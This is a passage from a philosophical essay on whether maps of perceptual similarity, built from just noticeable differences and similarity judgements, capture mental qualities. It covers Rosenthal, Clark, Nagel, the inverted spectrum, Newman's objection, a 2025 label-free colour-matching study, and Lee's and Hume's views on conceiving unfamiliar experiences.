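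Clark had suggested two ways of doing so. One, which he took from the philosopher W. V. Quine, is to train a response to a stimulus *a* and see whether it spreads to *b* but not to *c*. If it does, *a* is more similar to *b* than to *c*. Rosenthal objects that the test is inconclusive for many sets of stimuli, and that the results would almost certainly depend on which response the trainer chose. Clark's other suggestion is to measure how often the animal confuses each pair of stimuli. Rosenthal doubts that this would yield robust similarities. An animal hardly ever confuses stimuli that are far apart, so the frequency of its errors cannot show which of two distant stimuli is further away. The frequency is informative for close neighbours, but there the test is nearly the same as a test for JNDs.

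A map of what an animal can discriminate does not show that the animal has conscious experience. Rosenthal mentions a monkey with blindsight, the ability to respond to things without consciously seeing them, whose behaviour was remarkably detailed and natural. He proposes a test based on change blindness, the failure to notice a change in a scene, which researchers have found in humans, chimpanzees and pigeons. If an animal missed a change, but an independent measure showed that it had registered the change, Rosenthal thinks the best explanation would be that it perceived the change only unconsciously. That would mean that its species perceives consciously at other times. But an animal with no consciousness might produce the same results if it had two separate processes, only one of which controlled its trained response.

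### Clark's spaces and multidimensional scaling

Clark also places qualities in a space, but he does so by how similar they are to one another. He thinks a definition of a quality should describe these similarities and "mention no stimuli". Orange would be something like a reddish yellow, equally similar to red and yellow, and more similar to either than to turquoise.

Clark excludes stimuli because people with normal colour vision disagree about which ones look a given colour. When asked to choose the green chip that is neither yellowish nor bluish, each person reliably picks the same chip, but different people pick different chips. A chip that looks pure green to one person can look slightly blue to another. No single chip can therefore define pure green for everyone, although each person sees some chip as pure green. The whole group shares the same relations, but the stimuli that stand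 in them differ from person to person.

Rosenthal takes Clark to build his spaces from people's introspective comparisons of their own experiences. This reading fits Clark's definitions better than it fits his method of constructing a space. In *A Theory of Sentience*, Clark says that people discriminate stimuli, not qualities such as orange and red, and researchers use the results to order the qualities. If *x* matches *y* and *y* matches *z*, but *x* and *z* look different, then the quality of *y* belongs between those of *x* and *z*.

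Clark and Rosenthal disagree more clearly about what similarity is. Clark takes it to be the relation that defines a quality. Rosenthal derives the similarity of two qualities from the number of JNDs between the corresponding stimuli, so each quality depends only on its nearest neighbours. He rejects *holism*, the view that a quality depends on its relations to every other quality in the space, whereas Fink, Kob and Lyre (2021), in *A structural constraint on neural correlates of consciousness*, accept it as a consequence of identifying experiences by their structure. Berger and Brown nevertheless read Rosenthal's own theory as holistic, with some justification. Nearly every quality is one JND from its neighbours, so this description doesn't distinguish one quality from another. To do that, a researcher has to add either the particular stimuli, which Clark excludes, or the quality's position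 in the whole map, which makes the description holistic.

Researchers who start from judgements of similarity usually turn them into a map by *multidimensional scaling*. Participants see many triads of samples and judge whether the first sample in each is more like the second or the third. Each answer gives an inequality of the form *d*(red, orange) < *d*(red, yellow). A computer then searches for the arrangement of points whose distances best satisfy the inequalities, adding dimensions only if they improve the fit considerably. One triad constrains the arrangement very little, because any ranking of three unequal distances fits on a line, with the two least similar samples at the ends. A ranking would not have revealed whether A and C were 5 or 7 JNDs apart. With dozens of samples, however, the inequalities allow little variation in the points' positions. Rosenthal recommends the technique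 as a practical shortcut, and suggests that researchers might even use counts of JNDs to decide which samples are more similar. Clark had objected that JNDs vary in size, but Rosenthal thinks every other measure of similarity varies more.

### Whether similarity judgements are reliable enough

Rosenthal objects to introspective judgements mainly because nobody can check them independently. An experimenter knows which stimulus she presents but not which quality it produces, and the same stimulus may produce a different quality the next time. Apart from what people report, the only evidence about their qualities is what they can discriminate. He concludes that any check on the reports must itself rely on just noticeable differences (JNDs). But if reports and discriminations are the only evidence, confirming that a map of JNDs matches the qualities as people experience them also requires reports.

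Rosenthal also cites colour-matching experiments by Arend and Reeves in 1986 and by Cornelissen and Brenner in 1995. Participants were slower and less accurate, and found the task harder, when they had to match how colours looked to them rather than the colours of the objects. This is good evidence that attending to appearances is difficult, but it does not show that people are wrong when they say that orange is more like red than like green. Rosenthal agrees that this case is clear, but he doubts that comparisons in general are. He asks whether red is more similar to turquoise than to forest green, and it is hard to know even how to answer that.

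*Exploring the role of structuralist methodology in the neuroscience of consciousness* (Kob, 2023) reports the criticism that JNDs reflect perception rather than experience, since people can discriminate more finely than their experiences differ. Some researchers therefore prefer judgements of similarity. However, these can change with the context, and someone may judge *x* to be more like *y* than *y* is like *x*, whereas a true distance must be the same in both directions. Newer models deal with this by giving the dimensions different weights in different contexts. JNDs are sometimes asymmetric too, as Goodman showed, so neither method avoids asymmetry altogether.

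In the section *Just noticeable differences* of his paper on perceptual precision, Ned Block (2015) notes that people with absolute pitch can identify perhaps 100 pitches but discriminate many thousands. He raises the possibility that this fine discrimination misleads people about how precise their perceptual representations are. If so, a map of just noticeable differences might contain many more places than there are ways for a tone to sound.

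Holger Lyre, in *Neurophenomenal structuralism*, objects that just-noticeable differences (JNDs) are only "pairwise discriminations" and cannot put experiences in order. This is mistaken as a criticism of the map of stimuli. A list of pairs that someone can tell apart would contain no order, but a chain of JNDs does, because counting its steps gives distances. If A is 4 steps from B, B is 3 steps from C, and A is 7 steps from C, then B lies between A and C.

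The objection has more force against the order of *experiences*. Rosenthal answers that a subjective appearance just is how things seem to someone who perceives a certain type of stimulus, so the order of the stimuli settles the order of the appearances. If so, the number of just-noticeable differences (JNDs) between two stimuli must determine how different they look. Suppose a woman compares two pairs of colours. The colours in each pair are ten JNDs apart, but one pair looks much further apart to her than the other. Rosenthal would have to say that she is mistaken or that the comparison has no definite meaning. Lyre could say that she has found something the map leaves out.

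### From perceptual role to subjective appearance

Rosenthal's answer to Lyre depends on the claim that the map describes subjective appearances as well as perceptual roles. He admits that this needs an argument, since discrimination can occur without consciousness. His argument starts from the fact that people describe their experiences by mentioning things they might perceive. They say, for instance, that a colour looks more like the yellow of a lemon than that of a canary. Rosenthal takes such descriptions to reveal what an appearance consists in. If something appears red to a person, it seems to her as it does when she consciously sees something red. Seeing something red involves telling red from neighbouring colours, which is what the map represents.

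The weak point is the phrase "as it does when she sees something red", which identifies an appearance by when it normally occurs. A person blind from birth can understand the phrase and use it to refer to the appearance, just as someone who has never eaten pineapple can talk about how it tastes. He can then learn which colours a sighted person distinguishes from red, and by how many steps. None of this obviously tells him how red seems to the sighted person. Rosenthal says there is no other way to specify an appearance, so every theory must specify appearances his way. Even if he is right, the best available specification could be incomplete. He acknowledges that he takes for granted the notion of something appearing to someone. He would explain it by his theory that a mental state is conscious when a person is aware of being in it, though he says his account of qualities does not depend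 on that theory.

His own evidence also creates a difficulty, because it shows that appearances and perceptual roles have different structures. In an experiment by Diana Raffman, participants judged some pairs of slightly different colour patches to be the same. They then adjusted a coloured disk to match each pair, and, as Rosenthal reports, their settings tended to follow the wavelengths of the patches, so they had registered differences they did not consciously notice. Since appearances are coarser than discriminations, each appearance corresponds to a region of the map. Andrew Y. Lee (2021), in *Modeling Mental Qualities*, had already proposed regions for imprecise qualities, as when one sees something out of the corner of one's eye merely as red, not as any particular shade.

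Discriminations cannot show where one of these regions ends and the next begins, because people can also discriminate between places within the same region, so the researcher has to ask people how things seem. Rosenthal allows this, and calls sincere reports the gold standard for appearances. He holds that introspection can be wrong about which mental state a person is in, but never about how that state appears to her, so it is hard to see why he distrusts her when she says that two appearances seem similar. He can still object that "similar" has no clear meaning for distant colours, but that objection is to the question, not to the reliability of her answer.

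Rosenthal also uses the separation of quality and appearance to answer Nagel, who thought that the distinction between appearance and reality seems to make no sense for experience. He cites an experiment in which John Grimes altered pictures during viewers' rapid eye movements, when almost no visual information reaches the brain. In one case, 18 per cent of viewers missed a prominent central object changing from green to red. Rosenthal argues that their visual states must then have had the quality of red, though they still seemed to themselves to see green. In a replication, some viewers reported still seeing the original item. The experiment supports a distinction between what vision registers and what a person is aware of. Nagel could accept that distinction and reply that he was writing about appearance, since he thinks humans cannot conceive how sonar seems to the bat.

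### How much of Nagel's challenge this meets

Rosenthal thinks that mental qualities seem indescribable only because people try to describe them one at a time. Someone who has to say what orange is like without mentioning any other colour will soon resort to pointing at an orange. Block concludes that words can only point to something the reader has to experience. Rosenthal replies that many things are best understood through their relations, and that an objective description need not treat each quality in isolation. This is a good reply to Block but is less effective against Nagel. Rosenthal describes Nagel as denying that any objective account is possible, but Nagel expected a description of structure to convey a great deal and predicted only that it would leave something out.

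Nagel and Rosenthal also use "objective" differently. Rosenthal defines it for his purposes as "maximum intersubjective reliability", meaning public testability. A claim can be objective in his sense but not in Nagel's, like the one on which the ten sighted observers agreed. Conversely, a map based on careless introspection might be unreliable even though a Martian could understand every relation in it. Rosenthal knows the difference, and he accepts Lee's argument that purely structural relations are objective in Nagel's sense too. His method is meant to make claims about those relations testable.

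In that respect he improves on the schematic conception of sonar that Nagel allowed in 1974. Someone who measured a bat's JNDs could work out how many dimensions its sonar discriminations require and how fine those discriminations are, and another laboratory could check the result. Nobody would need to share the bat's point of view to understand the result.

Rosenthal goes further in saying it is "straightforward" to describe a quality to someone who has never had it, by comparing it with other experiences. That is true of an unfamiliar shade of orange if the listener has seen red and yellow. A sonar quality would have to be compared with qualities from another sense, and by Rosenthal's own criterion no chain of JNDs connects one sense to another. His method therefore gives no distance between a sonar quality and any colour a human knows. Even if sonar counts as a kind of hearing, JNDs relate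 stimuli for a single perceiver, so no chain connects how a tone sounds to a human with how an echo seems to a bat. A zoologist with the complete map would know only how the bat's sonar qualities relate to one another. Rosenthal would say that this already gives her an informative description of each one, because he holds that a quality's place among the others makes it the quality it is.

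## Whether a place in the space settles the quality

Very small maps are enough to test Rosenthal's claim that a quality's place among the others makes it the quality it is. If he is right, two different qualities can never share a place, and a listener who knows all the distances should be able to work out which quality is which. Whether she can depends on the shape of the map.

### Swapping qualities on a map

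Suppose a perceiver can distinguish three colours, A, B and C, and each is 4 JNDs from the other two. There are six ways to put the three colours in three places, and all six give the same list of distances. Someone who has only the list cannot tell which colour is A.

Now suppose the distances are unequal, like those between the tones in the earlier example:

*d*(A, B) = 4, *d*(B, C) = 3, *d*(A, C) = 5.

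Colour A is 4 JNDs from B and 5 from C, and B is 3 from C. Any rearrangement of the three colours would change some of these distances. If A and B changed places, for example, A would be 3 JNDs from C instead of 5. Each colour therefore fits a description that the others do not. B is the only one that is 3 JNDs from one colour and 4 from the other.

Mathematicians call a rearrangement that leaves every distance unchanged a *symmetry*. *inverting qualia with group theory*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies the idea to colours on a computer screen, each represented by three numbers, for red, green and blue. Some inversions reorder these numbers. There are again six possible orders, and each is a symmetry if the distance between two colours is measured geometrically, from their numbers alone. But people's judgements of similarity do not follow that geometry. Full-strength green looks much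 brighter than full-strength blue, so a viewer would notice if the two changed places.

### The inverted spectrum

Symmetry matters because of an old thought experiment, the inverted spectrum. Ross, in *Spectrum Inversion*, describes it as a case in which the same object looks radically different in colour to two people in the same viewing conditions, as different as red is from green. A tomato might look to Sally the way a lime looks to Otto, although both learned to call tomatoes red. Philosophers often ask whether such a difference could be undetectable. If it could, two people might agree about every relation among the colours and still experience different qualities, so the relations would not settle the quality.

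The inversion stays hidden only if Sally agrees with Otto about every similarity. The exchange must therefore preserve all the distances among the colours, which requires a symmetrical colour space, and Clark thinks the space is almost certainly not symmetrical. The most saturated yellow looks more like white than the most saturated red does, so someone with those two exchanged would disagree with everyone else about which is closer to white. People also discriminate wavelengths much more finely in some parts of the spectrum than in others. At dawn, reds and greens become visible before yellows and blues, and Clark infers that the dark end of the space bulges towards red and green first. He concludes that inversion is conceivable but that someone could in fact detect it.

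He also mentions that people can see objects as red or green when the objects are too small for them to tell yellow from blue. This would help a scientist detect an inverted perceiver, but it is a fact about which stimuli produce which qualities, not about relations among qualities, and Clark excludes such facts when he defines a quality. The relation of yellow to white is better evidence because it belongs to the space itself.

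Even so, a lumpy space rules out only a perfect inversion. An exchange of red and green might disturb the distances so little that ordinary conversation would never reveal it. The lumps are also products of human biology, as Clark says, and another species might have a symmetrical space. So the asymmetry supports the claim that place settles quality for human colours, but not for qualities in general.

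Clark can accept one kind of inversion. If tomatoes began to look green to Sally, and limes red, her green would still be green because it would still have the same similarities to her other colours. He rejects the idea that a quality could keep its character while moving to a different place in the space, such as an orange that most resembles blue, and says he finds this impossible to conceive. Many people would agree, but this shows only that orange must resemble red and yellow. The resemblances could be necessary to orange without being all there is to it, just as a square must have four sides but needs more than that to be a square.

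### Whether a symmetrical space would fold

Rosenthal considers what would follow if a quality space did have an axis of symmetry. The relations on one side would be identical with those on the other, so he argues that the space would represent the qualities on the two sides as identical and "would in effect fold over on itself". An inversion would then be impossible, because each pair of qualities to be swapped would be a single quality.

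The three equally distant colours show why this does not work. Folding A onto B would reduce the distance between them from 4 JNDs to zero, but that distance was part of the structure, and the experimenter found it by testing a perceiver who could tell A from B. According to Rosenthal's own principle, stimuli that a perceiver can tell apart produce different qualities, so this perceiver has three colour qualities, and the folded map would give her only two. Max Black made a similar point in 1952 about two exactly similar spheres in an otherwise empty universe. Any description in general terms that fits one also fits the other, yet there are two of them. A symmetrical map likewise settles how many qualities there are but not which is which.

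A defender of quality spaces has a better reply. She can deny that there is anything more to settle. If A and B have exactly the same relations, she can say, it makes no sense to ask whether Sally's A is the same quality as Otto's A or as his B. This position is coherent for two people but harder to hold for one person at two times. If Sally's A and B changed places overnight, everything of those colours would look wrong to her in the morning, provided she remembered the day before. The defender can answer that a relation *has* changed, since those things no longer look the way they did yesterday. But no map of Sally's qualities at a single time contains that relation, and nobody can make the corresponding comparison between Sally and Otto.

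In *Qualities and Consciousness*, Rosenthal says that undetectable inversion seems conceivable only to people who think consciousness is built into qualities, so that each person knows her own qualities from the inside and nobody else can know them. If other people can learn about her qualities from how she discriminates, they could detect an inversion. This argument works for an asymmetrical quality space but not for a symmetrical one, where an inverted person would discriminate exactly as everyone else does, whether or not consciousness is built into qualities.

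Rosenthal can still appeal to the stimuli. He describes the quality of seeing red as the one that enables a person to pick out red things, and tomatoes are red for both Sally and Otto. If that defines the quality, both of them have it and there is no inversion. But this answer relies on the quality's link to tomatoes as well as its place among the other qualities. Someone who believes in the inverted spectrum will also say that the link was never in doubt, and that the question was whether it could go with different qualities.

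### The same distances in two senses

An asymmetrical map rules out swaps within one sense, but a second sense could still have a map of the same shape. Suppose someone can distinguish three colours at distances of 4, 3 and 5 JNDs, and three tones at the same distances. No swap is possible among the colours or among the tones. But someone given both lists of distances, and told that one is about colours and the other about tones, still cannot tell which is which, because the distances are the same in both.

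The listener can learn from Rosenthal's JND bridges that the lists belong to different senses, but not which list belongs to which sense. If every colour changed places with the corresponding tone, the distances within each group would stay the same and there would still be no bridge between the groups. So the six qualities together form a symmetrical structure, even though neither group is symmetrical by itself. If qualities in symmetrical positions had to be identical, these colours would be these tones, and nobody who has both seen and heard would believe that.

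The defender may answer that real colours and real sounds differ in structure. Hues form a loop, while loudness runs from faint to loud without returning to its starting point, so a listener with the complete maps could tell them apart by their shapes. But this answer depends on biology, as the answer about the lumpy colour space did. The shapes are also much closer in some real cases. A person can judge the length of a stick by eye or by holding it between finger and thumb, and lengths run from short to long either way. Rosenthal himself holds that seen size and felt size are different mental qualities.

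Rosenthal can tell the senses apart by their stimuli, since people see through light and hear through vibrations in the air. Clark cannot easily do the same, because he defines a quality without mentioning stimuli. He would have to say either that two senses with the same structure have the same qualities, or that something besides structure makes their qualities different.

### Schlick on structure and content

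Moritz Schlick, the philosopher who led the Vienna Circle, thought that this difficulty affects everything people say about experience. In his 1932 London lectures, *Form and Content*, he argued that people can communicate structure but not content. A speaker can convey that green comes between blue and yellow in the order of the colours, but no sentence can express what occupies that place in her experience. Each listener has to fill in the structure from his own experience, as a child colours in an outline drawing. On this view, someone blind from birth could fill in the order of the colours with tones, and the conversation would go smoothly as long as the order was the same.

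Schlick and Nagel agree that a structural description leaves something out, but they disagree about who is affected. Nagel thought that one person can say what another's experience is like if the two are similar enough. Schlick thought that even two people with perfect colour vision communicate only structure, and that each supplies the content. On Schlick's view, Locke's blind man, who compared scarlet to the sound of a trumpet, would differ from a sighted listener only in the content he supplied.

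In *Positivism and Realism*, from the same period, Schlick considered the claim that two observers' experiences are alike in quality as well as having the same place in the order. He called this claim meaningless rather than false, because nothing could verify it. He therefore did not conclude that there are facts about other people's content that nobody will ever discover. Few philosophers still accept that a statement nobody can verify is meaningless. Without that principle, Schlick's content looks just like something that structural description leaves out. But if we keep the principle, it is hard to see what he was telling his lecture audience when he said that content exists and no one can express it.

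### Newman's objection

Schlick assumed that structure is informative. Four years earlier, the Cambridge mathematician M. H. A. Newman had shown that it may not be. Bertrand Russell had argued in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927) that people know only the structure of the physical causes of their perceptions. Newman replied that, if so, they know hardly anything about those causes.

His argument also applies to the 3, 4, 5 map. Someone might claim only that there are three things and some relation of distance among them, with distances of 3, 4 and 5, without saying what the things are or what the distance measures. We can then pick any three things, such as a teaspoon, the city of Paris and the number nine, and assign 4 to the pair of the teaspoon and Paris, 3 to Paris and the number nine, and 5 to the teaspoon and the number nine. If any such assignment counts as a relation, these three things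 stand in a relation with the required structure. The claim is therefore true of any three things, and a listener learns from it only how many things there are. The same procedure works for a map with thousands of places.

Russell conceded in a letter to Newman that his statements about knowing only structure were either false or trivial. He said he had not really meant them, because he had always assumed that some relations among perceptions also hold in the physical world.

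The structure does not distinguish genuine relations from invented ones. One might object that the teaspoon, Paris and the number nine are not genuinely related by distance, because someone has merely made a list, and Newman considered a reply of this kind. But insisting on a genuine relation adds something to the structure.

### Naming the relation

Defenders of quality spaces avoid the mistake that Newman found in Russell because they say which relation they mean. Rosenthal measures distance as the number of just noticeable differences (JNDs) between stimuli, a relation that does not hold between arbitrary objects. If an experimenter says that two tones are 4 JNDs apart for a certain listener, another experimenter can test the claim and may find it false.

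Clark also names his relation, in a more formal way. He uses Frank Ramsey's device for removing theoretical terms from a theory. One writes down everything the theory says, replaces each term with a variable, and puts "there are" in front. For colours, this gives a sentence of the form "There are qualities *x*, *y*, *z* and so on, such that *x* is equally similar to *y* and to *z*...", with a clause for each relation. "Orange" then means whatever has the place of *x* in the complete sentence. The sentence contains no colour words but keeps the word "similar", and Newman's objection applies only if one replaces that word with a variable too.

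Naming the relation keeps the description from being empty, but it does not settle which quality is being described. A listener blind from birth understands "similar" because it applies to sounds and textures as well as to colours. For the same reason, she cannot tell from the word whether a given map is of colours or of sounds with the same structure. The speaker could exclude the sounds by saying "similar in how they look", but to understand this the listener needs to know what it is for things to look a certain way, which the description was supposed to convey.

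The word "discriminable" avoids this problem if the speaker adds which stimuli people discriminate and with which organs. A blind listener can understand that sighted people use their eyes to sort surfaces by the light they reflect. This tells the listener that the map is about colour by identifying the qualities through their causes. The listener then knows which qualities the speaker means, much as someone can know from footprints which person a detective is looking for. To show that the listener also knows what the qualities are like, a defender needs a further argument that there is nothing more to a quality than its causes and its place in the space.

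### Clark on intrinsic qualities

Clark offers such an argument, at least about the place. An *intrinsic* property is one that a thing has by itself, whatever else exists. Orange seems intrinsic because a person who sees an orange patch does not seem to be aware of any relation to red or yellow. Clark compares this to the weight of a bag of groceries, which seems to belong to the bag but depends on the Earth's mass and how far away the Earth is. If the Earth lost its core, the groceries would weigh less. The philosopher David Chalmers complains that quality spaces do not explain "the intrinsic nature of a colour experience", and Clark replies that there is no such nature to explain.

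His main evidence comes from vision science. In 1948 Hans Wallach projected a disc of light onto a screen and surrounded it with a ring of light from a second projector. When Wallach brightened the ring without changing the disc, the disc looked darker. He then showed people two such displays and asked them to adjust one disc until both looked the same grey. The matching discs had roughly the same ratio of brightness to their own rings, although one could reflect up to ten times as much light as the other. Television works on the same principle. The screen looks grey when it is off, but a hat in the picture can look black when the set is on because the set adds light to the area around it.

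Clark draws similar conclusions about hue. He says someone incapable of seeing green could not see red, because the two are opposite ends of a single scale in the nervous system. The philosopher Joseph Levine had thought someone could have only reddish sensations. Clark agrees that this is conceivable but thinks it cannot happen. Further evidence is that a single cone in the retina cannot separate wavelength from intensity. A cone that responds best to light of 430 nanometres responds about half as readily at 480, so light at 480 produces the same response when it is twice as intense. The nervous system can separate wavelength from intensity only by comparing the responses of different kinds of cone, and Clark says it works entirely with relations after this stage.

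These findings are persuasive about what produces a colour quality, but it is less clear that they show what the quality consists in. Wallach found that the shade a person sees depends on a ratio between two amounts of light in front of her. Clark's theory is that a shade consists in its similarities to other shades, which are relations between shades rather than between amounts of light. Someone who believes in intrinsic qualities could accept all of Wallach's results and say that the ratio determines which intrinsic grey the person experiences. The weight comparison has the same limitation, because weight depends on the relation between a bag and the Earth, not on how similar one weight is to another.

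Clark argues more directly that if orange were intrinsic, its resemblance to red would be an accident of human vision, and the very same orange might have resembled blue instead. This is jarring, as he expects. But intrinsic properties can have necessary relations. A three-metre rod is necessarily shorter than a five-metre rod because of their lengths. In the same way, orange might necessarily resemble red because of what the two colours are like. The resemblance would then be a consequence of the qualities, whereas Clark takes the qualities to consist in such resemblances. Both accounts make the resemblance necessary, so its necessity does not favour either.

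### Byrne's case against mental qualities

Clark and Rosenthal both assume that the perceiver has qualities to map. Alex Byrne denies that there are any of the kind Rosenthal describes. In *Rosenthal on Mental Qualities*, he says that if there were mental qualities, the word "red" would have two meanings, one for a property of tomatoes and one for a property of states of mind. He argues that it has only one and concludes that there are no mental qualities.

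Rosenthal's evidence that "red" has two meanings includes the phrase "red experience", since an experience is not red in the way a tomato is. Byrne thinks the phrase is a philosophers' idiom, like "red tape", which people understand without giving "red" a special meaning. Rosenthal also points out that people call afterimages red. An afterimage is the coloured patch that seems to float on a white wall after one stares at something bright, and it cannot reflect light. Byrne replies that they are describing the patch, not their experience of it. If J. J. C. Smart was right that there is no patch but only an experience as of one, then "This afterimage is red" is false and needs no second meaning. Byrne adds that one can say an afterimage is exactly the same shade of red as a tomato. If "red" had two meanings, the comparison would sound as odd as "You and a low-carb diet are both healthy".

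Byrne is convincing about the word, but his step from the word to the qualities is weaker, because people might have mental qualities without having a word for them. He answers that Rosenthal cannot say this, since Rosenthal thinks that seeing is conscious when the perceiver has a thought about the quality of her own state. If everyone had such thoughts whenever they looked at a tomato, it would be strange if nobody had a word for what the thoughts were about.

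This answer works against Rosenthal but not against Clark. Clark follows Wilfrid Sellars, who distinguished the red of an apple from a counterpart property of the perceiver's state, written "red*". Sellars modelled these counterparts on the colours only in their pattern of resemblances and differences. Clark says that a perceiver need not be able to detect these properties in himself or even know that he has them. They are theoretical properties that explain how he tells things apart, and we would not expect ordinary language to have words for them.

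Byrne, following Fred Dretske, proposes that when someone consciously sees a tomato, the quality she is conscious of is simply the tomato's colour. Rosenthal objects that people can perceive colours without consciousness, and cites blindsight among his evidence. Byrne thinks the blindsight evidence is inconclusive, since people with the condition may have very poor conscious vision and be cautious about reporting it.

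If Byrne is right, the map describes colours in the world, and it is easy to say how colours differ from sounds, because they are different properties of things outside the perceiver. It would also follow that in an inverted spectrum case, where a tomato looks to Sally the way a lime looks to Otto, at least one of them is wrong about the tomato's colour. But Nagel's problem remains in a different form. Even if a person who has never been conscious of red knows everything about the surfaces of tomatoes, one can still ask whether she understands what it is like to be conscious of their colour.

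### Matching people's colours without labels

There is now direct evidence on whether human colour space is as lumpy as Clark thinks. Researchers who compare two people's similarity judgements usually assume that the red of one corresponds to the red of the other, because both looked at the same sample. That assumption rules out an inversion from the start. Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Is my "red" your "red"?*, tried to match the colours without making that assumption.

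Researchers asked 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 with colour blindness to judge online how different the two colours in a pair were. The set contained 93 colours, which make 4,371 pairs if each colour is also paired with itself. Each participant judged at most 162 pairs, too few to map one person's colours, so the researchers pooled the answers. They drew two separate groups of 128 people with typical vision and built a map of the colours from each group's answers. They then removed the colour names and had a computer search for the best match between the maps.

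The program used only the distances within each map. It looked for a way of pairing the points in one map with those in the other that kept the distances between points as similar as possible. There are too many possible pairings to check, so the program searched from 200 different starting positions and kept the solution with the least overall mismatch. The researchers put the names back only after this, to see whether red had been paired with red.

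They repeated this with 20 random pairs of groups. On average, the program matched 51 per cent of the colours to exactly the same colour in the other group, against about 1 per cent by chance. The right colour was among its three best candidates for 83 per cent of the colours, and among its five best for 94 per cent. Most errors were therefore small, such as confusing neighbouring shades.

None of the 20 comparisons produced an inverted match. If the colour map had a strong symmetry, an inverted match would have fitted about as well as the correct one, and some of the comparisons should have come out inverted. The result is good evidence that, for people with typical colour vision, the distances alone identify a colour's approximate place. Clark's claim that the space is lumpy enough to prevent a swap has passed a fairly demanding test.

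The same method failed to match the colour-blind participants with the others. In one such comparison, *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* reports a moderately high correlation of 0.57 between the distances in the two groups, yet the program matched only 7.53 per cent of the colours correctly. The correlation uses the colour labels, since it compares the distance between red and green in one group with the distance between red and green in the other. Two maps can therefore correlate reasonably well and still have shapes too different to match without labels.

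The implications of the successful match for experience are more controversial. Kawakita and colleagues say that matching structures are necessary but not sufficient for two people to have the same experiences. They also warn that people may judge similarity from their general knowledge of colours as well as from how the colours look. The philosopher Keith Allen attributes a stronger hypothesis to the research, that people with the same structure have identical experiences. He rejects it in *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken*, partly because language models can produce a matching colour structure and there is no reason to think they see colours. His criticism applies more to the enthusiastic coverage, such as a *New Scientist* report that called the study the strongest evidence yet for shared colour experience, than to the cautious statement in the paper.

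Averaging also limits the study. If a few people in each group had unusual colour qualities that affected their judgements, their answers would have made little difference to a map based on 128 people. In the University of Tokyo's announcement of the study, a member of the team says that comparisons between individuals are still to come. Such comparisons could reveal an imperfect inversion, in which someone's distances differ from everyone else's, but not one that left every distance the same. The program would report a perfect match between Otto and someone like Sally, whose qualities differ from his but have exactly the same arrangement.

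Allen raises another problem, which comes from holism and would remain even if a colour's place in the space did settle its quality. On a holistic view, if two people see red differently, they see every other colour differently too. Since no two people discriminate colours in exactly the same way, this seems to imply that no two people have ever had the same colour quality.

Clark can reply with his comparison to anatomy. No two people's noses have exactly the same shape, but anyone can find the nose on an unfamiliar face from its position relative to the eyes and mouth. Colours in different people might correspond in the same approximate way, and the label-free matches suggest that they do. But correspondence is weaker than identity. Two noses in corresponding positions can look very different, and so might two people's reds.

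## What can be understood of an experience one cannot have

Even if two different qualities can share a place in a map, someone who knows the map knows something about them. Andrew Y. Lee argued in 2024 that this is knowledge of what the experience is like, and that any creature with experiences of its own could have it. He wanted to vindicate Nagel's proposal for an objective phenomenology, and his argument does not require the map to determine the quality. Lee agrees with Nagel that a human who knew the whole structure of a bat's sonar experience would still lack some understanding of it.

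### Understanding a fact and knowing it

Lee keeps Nagel's distinction between subjective and objective facts but makes it more precise. He defines a point of view as a set of experiential capacities, which covers the experiences a creature could have as well as those it has had. The smell of cinnamon therefore belongs to the point of view of a person who could smell it but never has. An objective fact is one that creatures can understand from any *possible* point of view. If only existing creatures' points of view counted, facts about seeing red would become objective as soon as every creature without colour vision died out.

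Differences in intelligence do not make a fact subjective. Most animals cannot follow arithmetic, but nobody concludes that arithmetic is subjective. Lee also stipulates that zombies, which have no experiences, have no point of view. So he claims only that having some kind of experience is enough to understand certain facts about every other kind.

In Lee's sense, understanding a fact means grasping what it is for that fact to obtain. Perhaps nobody can find out whether the number of electrons in the universe is prime, but anyone with the concepts of an electron and a prime number understands what it would be for this to be so. Likewise, zoologists might never discover how many dimensions a bat's sonar experience has, yet still understand the claim that it has four. Nagel drew a similar distinction in 1974, saying that his point was about conceiving of the bat's experience, not knowing it.

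A physicalist might object that if the experience of red is a brain process, facts about the experience cannot be subjective while facts about the brain process are objective. Lee replies that he counts facts as finely as thoughts, and two thoughts can be about the same event even though some creature can think only one of them. His argument is therefore neutral on physicalism.

### Where phenomenal concepts come from

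Someone who thinks about what pain is like uses a *phenomenal concept*, a concept of an experience that lets one think about what having it is like. Lee holds that a fact is subjective when understanding it requires a concept that creatures can acquire only from certain points of view. He describes four ways of acquiring phenomenal concepts:

- *Introspection.* A person attends to her own pain and forms a concept of it. This works only for experiences she has, and perhaps not for all of those, since she may be unable to form a concept of something at the edge of her attention.
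- *Abstraction.* From one experience of red she forms a concept of experiences of red in general. She still has to start from an experience she has had.
- *Extrapolation.* She forms a concept of a quality she has never experienced, but which varies along dimensions she already has concepts for.
- *Recombination.* If she has seen red and heard a trumpet, but never both at once, she can put the two concepts together. She needs to have the parts already.

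Lee finds it plausible that even a creature that did all this perfectly could not form concepts of experiences radically different from its own. Nagel needed the stronger claim that sonar in particular is unlike anything humans can experience. Lee says only that perhaps some experiences of bats and octopuses are out of human reach. To explain why some facts are subjective, he needs only some possible experience that differs enough from those of some possible creature.

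David Hume held in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748) that the mind can only combine, rearrange, enlarge or reduce what the senses and experience provide. People conceive of a golden mountain by joining gold to a mountain, and of a virtuous horse by joining the virtue they know from their own feelings to the shape of a horse. Someone born blind therefore has no notion of colours, and someone who has never drunk wine has no notion of its taste. Hume applied this to character too, saying that a selfish person cannot easily conceive the heights of friendship. He also thought it uncontroversial that other beings may have many senses "of which we can have no conception", which is close to what Nagel said about bats two centuries later.

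### The missing shade of blue

Hume admitted one exception. He imagined a man who in thirty years has seen every colour except one shade of blue. When the man sees all the other shades of blue arranged from deepest to lightest, he notices a gap where the missing one should be, because the two colours on either side differ more than any other neighbours in the row. Hume thought most people would agree that the man could supply the missing shade from his imagination. He kept his general rule because he considered the case so singular that it was "scarcely worth our observing".

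The exception extends well beyond Hume's missing shade of blue. Nothing distinguishes that shade from any other, so the same reasoning applies to every colour that has close neighbours. Musical tones, warmth and sweetness also come in graded series. Lee treats the missing shade as a standard example of extrapolation.

The man relies partly on the order of the shades and partly on how the neighbouring ones look. Suppose there are seven shades, S1 to S7, each one JND from the next, and S4 is missing. The experimenter's figures for the shades in the row are then

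*d*(S1, S2) = *d*(S2, S3) = *d*(S5, S6) = *d*(S6, S7) = 1, but *d*(S3, S5) = 2.

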